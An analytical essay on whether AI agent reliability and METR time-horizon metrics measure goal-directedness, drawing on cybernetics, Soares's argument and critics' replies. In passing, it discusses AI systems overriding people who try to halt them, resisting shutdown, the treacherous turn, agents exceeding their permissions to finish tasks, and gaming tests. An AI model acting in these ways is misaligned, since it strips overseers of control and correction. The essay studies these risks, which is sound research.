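# Do agent reliability and time-horizon metrics measure goal-directedness?

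## Background: reliability figures and a behavioural definition of goal-directedness

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It acts, receives the result and acts again until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Developers and outside evaluators describe agents with a few figures, mainly how long a task an agent can finish, how often it succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task, and how well it recovers when something goes wrong. Goal-directedness is an older idea, from cybernetics and the philosophy of biology. On the behavioural definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it keeps reaching the same outcome when circumstances disturb its path.

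An agent that consistently finishes long tasks and recovers from its errors looks very much like a system that keeps arriving at the same outcome. If the figures do measure goal-directedness, the more reliable agents that developers sell are also more goal-directed, which matters because many arguments about AI risk depend on that property. Otherwise, better figures may have little bearing on those arguments.

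### Agents, tasks and runs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. One attempt at a task is a run, or a "trial" in the guide. A model's outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat each task. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, ran each model around eight times on each task for its best-known measurements, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

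The outcome of a run is the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes with a message saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, not the message, which is only part of the transcript.

The scaffold is the ordinary software between the model and the tools that runs the loop, calls the tools and handles retries. According to the guide, an evaluation of "an agent" is always an evaluation of the model and its scaffold together. Some of the agent's persistence may therefore come from the scaffold. Another Anthropic engineering post, on long coding sessions, mentions a method in which hooks or scripts keep an agent going. A model that would have stopped after an hour can then continue because a few lines of code restart it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for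 AI Systems*, treat the agent as a closed loop whose reliability depends on the whole loop as well as on the model's output. A behavioural definition must likewise attribute persistence to the combined system, and anyone who wants to know about the model alone must find a way to separate out the scaffold's contribution.

### Three kinds of figure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in human expert time, so a two-hour horizon refers to work that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the agent needs. Consistency figures describe how closely repeated runs of one task agree. The strictest, pass^k, is the probability that k separate runs all succeed. For example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three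 times in a row only about 42% of the time. Recovery figures describe what happens after a setback. Some count the errors from which an agent gets back on course. Others compare success with and without injected faults such as tool timeouts, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

These figures may share a cause. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that proposed the time horizon, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning. This explanation is close to a description of goal-directedness.

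Pan and colleagues define a reliable system as one that performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. Goal-directedness differs from this in two ways. It concerns whatever outcome the system converges on, intended or not, and it becomes visible when conditions differ from those planned for.

### The behavioural definition

A system's target is the outcome its behaviour converges towards, whether or not anyone asked for that outcome. A perturbation is a change in the starting conditions, or an event along the way, that would spoil a fixed plan. A system shows convergence under perturbation when it reaches the same target across many perturbations by changing how it gets there, and its goal-directedness is the degree to which it does this. A system can meet this definition whether or not it has feelings or inner states. The degree is meaningful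 only relative to a range of perturbations. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through a cold night but not through a power cut.

The behavioural definition of goal-directedness goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. It counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as aiming at some final condition. A clock doesn't qualify, because its orderly motion isn't directed at any final condition. A gun doesn't either, because although its owner uses it for a purpose, hitting the target is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, because signals from the target correct its course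 as it travels, which is a form of negative feedback. Later philosophers put more weight on flexibility. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Richard Braithwaite in 1953 looked for behaviour that reaches its goal in varied circumstances, and in the 1970s Ernest Nagel defended an account based on plasticity and persistence, which Okasha (2022) compares with its rivals in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. In wording close to Bedau's in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to contingencies that threaten to keep it from the goal. Both criteria reappear in AI safety, where Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it causes that outcome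 from many starting setups and despite many obstacles. Experimenters have since begun to test language-model agents in similar ways. For example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and checked whether it still headed for its goal.

Turning the two marks into numbers took longer. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure persistence by counting moves. Let N be the number of moves a creature makes, G the number that bring it nearer the goal, and R the share of moves that would bring it nearer by chance alone. Then persistence is

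P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

Half of all random moves on an open line go the right way, so R is 0.5. A random walker scores 0, a creature that gets three moves in four right scores 0.5, and one that never steps back scores 1. *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient scored about 0.04 along most of the channel, or roughly 52 right moves in every 100. Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how fast the path lengthens as the starting point moves further from the goal, compared with a straight run.

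The two scores, persistence and plasticity, can differ. Someone who zigzags towards a goal, nearly always gaining a little ground, is persistent but not very plastic, while mostly drifting and occasionally making a long, direct dash towards the goal shows high plasticity but low persistence. A single number for goal-directedness may therefore be an average of different things. The correction for chance matters at least as much for AI agents, because it requires estimating how much of the movement towards the goal would have happened anyway.

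### A script and a re-planner

Suppose a travel office has two ways of booking the same flight. One is a fixed script that repeats clicks and keystrokes someone recorded once, such as typing the date in the second box and pressing the button at a certain spot. The other is a re-planning agent, which reads the page after every step and chooses the next step based on what is there. For three months the airline doesn't change its website, and both make the booking every time.

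We can't tell them apart from this record of successes. Both succeed k times in a row for any k the office tries. If the booking takes a person ten minutes, both can do a ten-minute task. The script may even look like the better product, because it takes the same actions each time and costs almost nothing.

Then the airline redesigns its site. The date box becomes a calendar, a new page offers seats before payment, and an advertisement fills the button's old position. The script types into empty space, clicks on the advertisement and halts, leaving no reservation in the database. The agent picks the date from the calendar, skips the seats and books the flight. This difference gives an observer the first grounds for calling the agent goal-directed with respect to the booking and the script hardly so, though the script arguably showed a little goal-directedness by coping with a different fare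 each day. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave a biological example similar to the script. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog is likely to correct the strike once it has begun.

An average success rate can also hide this difference. Suppose the site changes in 2 runs out of 100, the script fails only those two, and the agent succeeds in all 100. The overall success rates are 98% and 100%, but on the two perturbed runs they are 0% and 100%. If two systems do equally well on unperturbed runs, their overall success rates can't differ by more than the share of runs that are perturbed. So on a test with very few perturbed runs, a script can score almost the same as an agent that persistently pursues its goal.

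### Four questions for any metric

The example was easy to interpret because it specified the target, when the disturbance came, how each system responded, and that the agent had the skill to cope. With real metrics, we can't assume any of this, so we have to ask about each point.

A success rate measures how often an agent reaches the outcome that the test's designer chose, but the agent's behaviour may converge on a different outcome. If an agent always buys the cheapest fare when the customer asked for a direct flight, the grader records repeated failures, even though the behaviour converges firmly on the cheapest fare. Anthropic describes a milder, real case from the benchmark τ2-bench. On a flight-booking problem, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and so failed the test as written. Its solution was better for the user, which a pass-or-fail result alone would not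 have shown.

*Do perturbations occur, and does anyone record them?* Good testing practice limits perturbations. Anthropic's guide notes that effective tests of coding agents usually rely on stable environments, which help developers tell whether a change in the score comes from the agent. As in the three quiet months, an agent in a stable environment faces few disturbances. Some still arise because agents make mistakes, and a mistake can leave the agent in a situation that no fixed plan covers. These episodes appear in the transcript of the run but generally not in the score. Evaluators can also create perturbations deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues do this by, for instance, renaming a tool's parameters or reordering the fields in its output.

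*Does the agent reach the target by changed means?* A booking script can survive a brief outage if one added line tells it to wait ten seconds and press the button again. Its success rate under that fault may then equal the agent's, though it only repeats the same action. Scaffolds contain retry lines like this. Success after a fault is therefore weak evidence that a system changed its means until someone checks what it did between the fault and the success.

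*Is persistence separated from knowledge and skill?* If the new site has a payment step that the agent's tools cannot operate, the agent may try the mobile site, then a partner airline, then the telephone booking form, and still end with no ticket. It then scores zero, the same as the script. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Conversely, a very skilled agent may get every step right first time, and its perfect score then gives no evidence of what it does after a setback. In Lee and McShea's formula, when every available move leads towards the goal, R equals 1 and persistence is undefined. A checkout page with a single "continue" button comes close to this case. This is probably the hardest of the questions to satisfy, because finding a way round an obstacle is itself a skill, and it is not obvious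 that any experiment could completely separate persistence from skill.

The remaining questions are whether the existing metrics pass this test and, if so, what a rising score means for risk. A metric that fully passed would be a measure of goal-directedness, whatever its name. A partial pass is harder to interpret. An agent's time horizon might double because the model knows more about software, with no change in what happens after something breaks, or because the agent now works around failures that used to end the run. The score would be the same in both cases, but the difference matters a good deal for arguments in which human interference becomes one more obstacle for an AI to get around. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder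 to measure", which makes it more pressing to know what the metrics have been measuring.

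## The argument that long-task ability and goal-directedness are one property

In November 2023, Nate Soares argued that an AI's ability to do long tasks and its tendency to act as though it wants things are "more-or-less the same fact". If he was right, an agent's time horizon can hardly rise unless its goal-directedness rises too. He wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in response to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when the forecasters of goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that those models were also poor at long tasks, such as big, unfamiliar engineering projects, and he thought nobody should have expected them to want things before they could do such tasks.

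### Soares's reasoning, step by step

Soares wrote informally and called the post "vague" himself, but his reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. No fixed plan covers such obstacles, so an agent that succeeds must revise its plan as they appear.
3. Each revision must turn the agent back towards the same target. An agent that drifts off towards something new at every obstacle won't reliably hit what it first aimed at.
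4. To keep turning back towards one target, whatever gets in the way, is to want that target "in the behaviorist sense".
5. Therefore an agent that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants something in the behaviorist sense.

Wanting in this sense means converging on the same outcome despite perturbations. Soares gives the example of a blender. Nobody would normally say it wants to blend apples, but if it spat out the oranges in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals without knowing anything about how it worked.

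The argument depends heavily on the claim that a fixed plan isn't enough for a long task. A supporter defended this claim in the comments by quoting an earlier remark by Soares about biological experiments. A researcher who tried to write out a whole project in advance would need a branch for every possible result, and more branches for every experiment that each result might suggest. The plan would soon be too big to store. It would also take too long to write, because a surprising result can force the researcher to rethink the subject, and a complete plan would have to include this rethinking even for results that never occur. It takes much less work to keep reasoning during the project and respond to the results that do occur. Even chess is too complicated for a program to set all its moves before the game, so it has to check the board each turn.

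Soares also argues that the target an AI ends up pursuing need not be the one its developers trained it for or the one its users ask for. In his analogy, aliens watching early humans might have concluded that people were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Birth control later showed that people had been pursuing a messier set of goals, such as good meals and company, which had happened to go along with having descendants. One commenter doubted that attentive aliens would have made this mistake, since people have probably tried to have sex without pregnancy for as long as they have understood the connection. If so, observers can sometimes use behaviour alone to distinguish two targets, but only by watching cases where the targets conflict.

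He also argues that people who step in may become obstacles to an AI's plans. An AI that is very good at noticing what has gone wrong with its plans and finding another way to proceed may apply the same skill when someone tries to shut it down. One can accept the five steps and reject both of these claims, for example by holding that a well-trained agent wants exactly what its user asks for, including stopping when told.

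*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (January 2024) makes a longer argument with a similar structure. It argues that developers have to specify hard tasks by their outcomes, so the AI must be robust to new obstacles, but that training on external behaviour leaves many details of the AI's goals open. The last point is a reason to expect unintended targets, a claim Soares admitted he had hardly argued for.

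### One observation, two reactions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, restated the argument more sharply in a review of the post for an annual vote on the forum's best work. He argued that people worried about AI risk are relieved that language models don't seem to try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own. Technologists and venture capitalists notice the same limitation when they discuss why no AI can yet found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos, but they are disappointed and try to fix it. Any progress they make therefore removes some of the reason for the first group's relief.

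Byrnes thought this insight was important but not new, and he voted against the post because it made obvious points in a meandering way. He gave a similar example, in which people may admire an AI for its unconventional solutions and then complain that it sometimes games its tests, although the same ability produces both.

Customers want an agent that still books the flight after the airline has redesigned its website. If goal-directedness means getting the booking made despite such disturbances, a developer who makes the agent more reliable in this way also makes it more goal-directed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, similarly describes problem-solving over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". It adds that this behaviour is economically useful and that the leading AI companies are explicitly trying to achieve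 it. *Resources for Chapter 3*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that to behave as though it wants things, an AI must reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipate obstacles and adapt to changing circumstances.

However, the extra step doesn't work for every kind of reliability. Byrnes was talking about AIs that pursue long-term goals autonomously, and a developer can make an agent more reliable without making it better at that. For example, the travel office could persuade the airline to provide a booking interface that never changes. The agent's success rate would rise because the obstacles were gone, and the recorded script's success rate would rise just as much. So the argument applies to improvements in how an agent copes with obstacles, and we can't tell from a success rate alone whether the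 agent has improved in that way.

### Does a prompted target count?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that more powerful AIs are more likely to want things in the behaviorist sense, but he thought Soares had overstated the link with long tasks. A system that is good at saying which action would produce the most X may want X, or it may just be good at predicting what actions lead to, and will answer equally well when someone asks about Y. If we give such a predictor tools and tell it to achieve X, it will find ways around the obstacles to X. It then meets Soares's definition, though whoever wrote the prompt can redirect it by writing a different one.

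If an employee in the travel office changed the date on the request from Tuesday to Wednesday, the agent that worked around the new calendar and the seat page to book Tuesday would do the same to book Wednesday. Nothing in its record suggests that it would resist the change. Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He thought the case for danger switched between two meanings of "want". An agent that completes a long task almost automatically counts as wanting to complete it. An AI that would undermine its developers' safety measures wants something in a much stronger sense, and the ability to complete long tasks doesn't establish that an agent wants anything in that sense.

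Christiano argued instead that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied reward during training. He expected this tendency to grow as models become more generally competent, so every new model would give some evidence about it, regardless of the length of its tasks. He asked Soares to name a task that no AI would manage before it became "want-y", and suspected that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had sped up research tenfold.

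Another critic described how a system might achieve long-term outcomes without any part of it aiming at them. In a six-month project, a human could review each hour of the AI's work and rate how good its actions look for the project as a whole. Training on these ratings may produce an AI that tries to take actions the reviewer will like, with no interest in how the project turns out. The critic compared this to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting the work. Someone objected that companies depend on people wanting things, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The critic agreed but doubted that these wants have to be long-term, and thought that how long-term they are matters a lot for how dangerous a system is.

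The same critic argued that the agents of the time were reassuring because people had designed the prompts and scaffolds that kept them on course, and because anyone could read their intermediate goals in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. But the critic admitted that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023, so this part of the reply is weaker.

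Soares's defenders answered that wanting produced by a prompt still counts as wanting. One of them agreed that an AI whose wants people could see and control would be very safe, but said it would still have wants. Soares's title said only that long-task ability correlates with wanting, not that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. On this view, we should first settle whether long-task ability brings wanting with it, and then ask whether people will be able to see and change what the AI wants. The defender also treated wanting as a matter of degree, which a suitable prompt or scaffold can change. Christiano found this puzzling as a defence of Soares, because language-model agents could already get around obstacles, while Soares had written that AIs of the day showed little want-like behaviour.

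The defenders seem right about the definition and Christiano about the risk. If goal-directedness means converging on a target despite perturbations, it is a property of the whole agent, whether the target came from training, a prompt or the scaffold. A reliability metric could therefore track goal-directedness perfectly without measuring how easily a user can change the target.

Another commenter predicted that AIs would manage long pieces of work, such as novels with foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". They put a 70% chance on AI-written novels winning at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookstore by December 2025. If that happened, they were 85% confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. They expected most of the agency in deployed systems to come from scaffolds that prompt for it in a loop of planning,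 criticism and execution.

Nobody could say how to measure "tool-like". One reply was that this problem was almost the whole disagreement, and that a precise test would require many more scientific insights. The forecaster thought a rough test would do, such as asking a random group of AI researchers how much a given system seemed to want things. Without an agreed test, even a clear result on the novels would not have changed either side's view.

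### What is true by definition

Soares wrote that an AI succeeding at long tasks without having more wants would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". It would be a contradiction only if the meanings of the words ruled it out, whereas whether it would be a surprise depends on what tasks and AIs are like.

One commenter expressed the part that follows from the meanings as a bound on probabilities. Call an event a wrench for task X if it stops less able systems from completing X but not more able ones. If a system completes X with probability p, then the wrenches that defeat it can have a total probability of at most

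1 − p.

An agent that makes the booking in 99% of runs can be vulnerable only to obstacles that occur in at most 1% of runs. If obstacles are common and would spoil any fixed plan, a high success rate implies that the agent changes its methods to reach its target. Such behavior is convergence under perturbation, and no experiment could refute the implication. But the commenter added that if the argument is trivial, so are its consequences, and that a substantive case for risk needs further assumptions.

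The bound also shows that a success rate may reveal little about rare events. Suppose a person tries to halt the booking agent in 1 run out of 1,000, and the office counts every halted run as a failure. An agent that always stops when asked can still succeed in up to 99.9% of runs. To reach 99.99%, an agent would have to override the person in at least nine out of ten of those runs. If the office leaves halted runs out of the count, an agent that always stops can still get a perfect score. Very high reliability therefore pressures an agent to resist people only if the scoring penalises stopping.

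The definition can also become too loose to be useful. Another commenter noted that any sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function, or way of scoring outcomes. If we can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, everything is goal-directed and we can predict nothing. We avoid this by naming the target and the obstacles beforehand. Some critics doubt that the vocabulary helps even then. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the blog *Computational Complexity*, grants that a crafty, sentient AI set on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. This objection doesn't affect the bound. It applies when we use a pattern of success to predict how an AI will behave elsewhere, which the definition can't justify by itself.

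### Do today's long tasks contain such obstacles?

The argument depends on long tasks having many unforeseen obstacles, but a task can be long simply because there is a lot to do. Copying 600 forms at a minute each takes a person ten hours, and a script might copy them all without any unexpected problems. Christiano made a similar point about foreshadowing. A writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then write the story with hints of that event. This requires length and memory but involves few unforeseen obstacles.

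A commenter who was partly sympathetic to Soares suggested treating long-task ability as a proxy for the strength of an agent's wants. The proxy is imperfect because long tasks don't always involve varied situations and complex obstacles, though the commenter thought it might still work well in realistic cases. If that is right, how well METR's time horizon measures goal-directedness depends on what its longer tasks contain as well as how long they take.

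Many tests may leave out the kind of difficulty Soares had in mind. Tanmay Gupta of the Allen Institute for AI complains in *From Prediction to Action* that many impressive AI results come from proxy tasks, which end after a single prediction or output. Economically meaningful tasks take a sequence of actions in a complex environment, where each action changes the situation for the next. Gupta wanted research in 2026 to move decisively to such tasks. Coding has already moved some way in this direction, since an agent may now search through a codebase, run tests and return working software. A failed test is roughly the kind of obstacle Soares meant, because the agent has to respond to it, though it's a fairly predictable one.

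The argument also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A commenter imagined an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, giving someone the design for a fusion power plant and instructions for managing the project. The oracle would contribute to a very long task without acting on the world. Someone replied that it would have to anticipate obstacles at least as well as an agent does, because it couldn't watch events and adapt. This person concluded that wanting in the behaviorist sense may be the wrong property to look at, since it depends more on the interface between the AI and the world than on the thinking behind it. Soares's earlier remark raises a different problem. If the world is too complicated for a complete plan, a useful oracle must either provide a plan that includes running a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for new observations and advise one step at a time.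 Either way, the whole arrangement adapts to obstacles, even if the oracle never uses a tool.

Whether an agent keeps to a single target is also an empirical question. A scaffold might pass a model one small goal after another, with the overall aim appearing only in the sequence. In a grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues found that an agent's performance changed with the difficulty of the task but held up under changes that left the difficulty the same, which is encouraging evidence for a stable target in a very simple world. They also note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems, so it would be premature to assume that an agent that completes a ten-hour task held one target throughout.

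### Does persistence carry over?

Soares's chess example shows that a system can meet the definition of wanting without being dangerous. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves steers the board towards checkmate, and to that extent it behaves as though it wants to win. A critic replied that the program will do nothing if someone flips the board over, swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves for it. Either the program counts as wanting to win, in which case we can infer little from wanting about behaviour in the real world, or it doesn't, and long-term planning is possible without wanting.

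The dilemma is somewhat weaker once we specify the range of perturbations. The program is highly goal-directed when its opponent makes legal moves, but not at all when someone flips the board. So strong persistence within one range doesn't guarantee any persistence outside it. Soares's argument requires the skill to carry over from obstacles such as a broken web page to a person trying to shut the system down, and perhaps from the assigned target to some other one.

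The sympathetic commenter who called long tasks a proxy reasoned that if an AI can robustly handle real obstacles while pursuing a task, it can also handle the limits that people have placed on it. This is fairly plausible as a claim about ability, since finding another route to a server may take the same skill whether a fault or an administrator has closed the first one. But it doesn't follow that the AI will use the ability against people. Another commenter distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one. People can take up almost any goal for a while without devoting their lives to it, and an assistant could work hard on each request without a larger plan of its own. A third compared many human wants to an apple-pie business that forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to keep itself going.

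Byrnes accepts that long-task ability and goal-seeking go together but sees three ways the danger might not follow. One is that an AI might want to complete a long task and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as people can. If the second desire is strong enough, it will win when the two conflict. In the travel office, this agent would try every legitimate way of getting the ticket but would stop if the customer cancelled. Its record on uninterrupted bookings could match that of an agent that ignores cancellations, so the office would have to test a cancellation to find out which kind it had.

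Developers might also build the want so that it doesn't generalise dangerously to unfamiliar situations. Byrnes is concerned with the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it has a chance to succeed by turning against people. He thinks supervising how an AI works, instead of its results, could in principle prevent such a turn from ever looking attractive to the AI, but he is sceptical about the practicalities. Ordinary reliability tests would be poor evidence that this had worked, because they don't give the AI a chance to succeed by turning against people.

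His remaining suggestion is to keep people involved in AIs' decisions rather than build AIs that achieve long-term goals autonomously. This conflicts with the commercial pressure he describes in his restatement. It also makes time horizons harder to interpret, since an agent that asks for approval at every important step might help with very long projects but complete few of them alone.

Some agents have exceeded their permissions in order to finish a task, which is some evidence that persistent agents can override limits set by people. But these agents may have been pursuing the task someone gave them, so the cases support Soares's claim about people becoming obstacles more directly than his claim about unintended targets.

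## What the task-length horizon measures

Soares argued that long-task ability and goal-directedness rise together. If he is right, METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of long-task ability, should already track goal-directedness. How well it does so depends on how METR converts successes and failures into a number of hours, and on what happens to agents during the tasks.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

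METR starts by timing people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. For most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and had them work in the same environment as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

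Next, an agent attempts every task, six times in METR's current procedure, and a program scores each run. METR counts the run as a success or a failure and fits a curve to the results. If S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take people a time t, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

The fit estimates two numbers for each agent. The first is h, the 50% horizon, which is the value of t at which S(t) is one half. The second is b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

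Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks and in 20% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^b, so with times in minutes, (h/30)^b = 4 and (h/480)^b = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^b = 16, so b is 1 and h, the 50% horizon, is 120 minutes. On the fitted curve, the agent would succeed in about 67% of runs on one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A real fit uses all the tasks at once and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

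The hours are imprecise. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR's method also ignores the time people spend on failed attempts. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for those attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. The choice of people to time matters even more. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the maintainers did, with one repair taking a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

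Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for AIs, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A tenfold rise in the horizon can hardly correspond to a fixed gain in goal-directedness if it doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

### Human hours and agent actions

Task length is the time a person takes to complete the task. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would write a little, test it and try again, and they have less to look up. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, said that agents take something like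 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each.

An agent can complete a task that takes people hours without needing much persistence. A person who took eight hours to write a program may have spent most of that time dealing with errors that an agent never meets, because it writes the program correctly the first time. Human completion time is therefore a much better indicator of the obstacles a person faces than of those an agent faces.

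Rein explained that METR uses human time anyway because it wanted to factor out expertise, which it does by timing people who already have the expertise a task needs. Most benchmarks measure progress by using problems that fewer and fewer people can do. But models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, and still often failed at things only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein thought that what remained after factoring out expertise might be "closer to something like agency". His rough intuition was that it would reflect the number of actions a task requires, but he didn't want to over-claim. He had also become more pessimistic about counting actions, which METR had tried without getting much insight.

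The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a difficulty for this plan. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation for someone who knows how, but the equation requires far more background knowledge. METR's procedure therefore removes expertise from task length but not from the agent's score, so an agent's horizon may rise just because it has learned calculus.

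METR excludes tasks that are long only because there is a lot to do. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same rule copying 600 forms would count as a one-minute task. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This is close to Soares's picture of long tasks. But the suite also has tasks that are long for other reasons. One is to find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files. Rein said this task depended more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

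### Recovery in the transcripts

METR attributes longer horizons partly to models adapting better to their mistakes, and it bases this on reading transcripts. Its researchers sampled 31 failed runs by an agent based on a GPT-4 model and 32 by an agent based on o1, a later OpenAI model, and gave each run one label.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
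| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

An agent that repeats failed actions might keep running the same command and getting the same error. Like the booking script with a retry line, it is persistent in the everyday sense but doesn't change its means. The drop in such cases from 12 to 2 is therefore the most direct evidence that the later agent was better at the kind of adaptation that goal-directedness requires.

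However, early abandonment doubled. METR used this label when an agent stopped partway and submitted either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. Repetition and abandonment together account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32. The combined share hardly changed, but o1 failed more often by stopping and less often by getting stuck. METR notes that o1's failures came from harder tasks, since it had succeeded at the easier ones, so the comparison may be unfair to o1. Some abandoned runs may also show carelessness more than a lack of persistence.

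The agents had different scaffolds too. METR gave o1 a new one because the model seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. At each step, o1 proposed three commands based on its plan and three that ignored the plan, then scored all six. The scaffold ran the command with the highest average score. GPT-4's scaffold ran the one command the model produced. Generating alternatives to the plan at every step might well reduce repetition by itself, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the model.

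In transcripts from one debugging task, an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place and never fixed the error, despite many attempts. On the same task, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place and tried several times to repair the file with a text-editing command, creating indentation errors and duplicate functions. It then rewrote the whole file instead. The second agent showed convergence under perturbation on a small scale, because it kept the target and changed the method, although it had caused the perturbation itself.

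These transcripts are a small, old sample. o1 came out in December 2024, and many later models have much longer horizons. The table also covers only failed runs, so it can't give a recovery rate, which would also require counting setbacks in successful runs. METR already uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may have cheated, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Similar methods could probably count setbacks and recoveries in all of the thousand or so runs in an evaluation. Those counts would be much better evidence about goal-directedness than 63 labelled failures.

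### Clean tasks and messy ones

Most of the perturbations in METR's tasks come from the agents' own mistakes, because the tasks themselves introduce few. METR lists several ways its suite is easier than real work. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it, no other agents compete or cooperate, and a single mistake rarely ruins a run. The tasks also need little outside context and come with clear instructions.

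METR scored the longer tasks for "messiness". Two contractors and a researcher gave each task one point for each of 16 features it had. Some features are perturbations or make perturbations harder to recover from, such as an environment that changes by itself, an opponent that exploits weak play, or the possibility that an early mistake permanently lowers the best possible score. Others make the target harder to identify or progress harder to judge, such as incomplete scoring rules or no way to check an answer before submitting it. Because the score counts both kinds of feature, it doesn't measure perturbations alone, and two tasks with the same score can be difficult in very different ways.

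The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected for a task of that length. However, agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

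This is modest evidence that agents were getting better at coping with disorder, and not only at following a clear path. It is modest because even the messier half was fairly clean and the judgements are subjective. Rein said one of his colleagues wouldn't call any of the tasks messy, since a program scores them and they come with instructions on what to do, whereas much of the difficulty in real work is deciding what to do.

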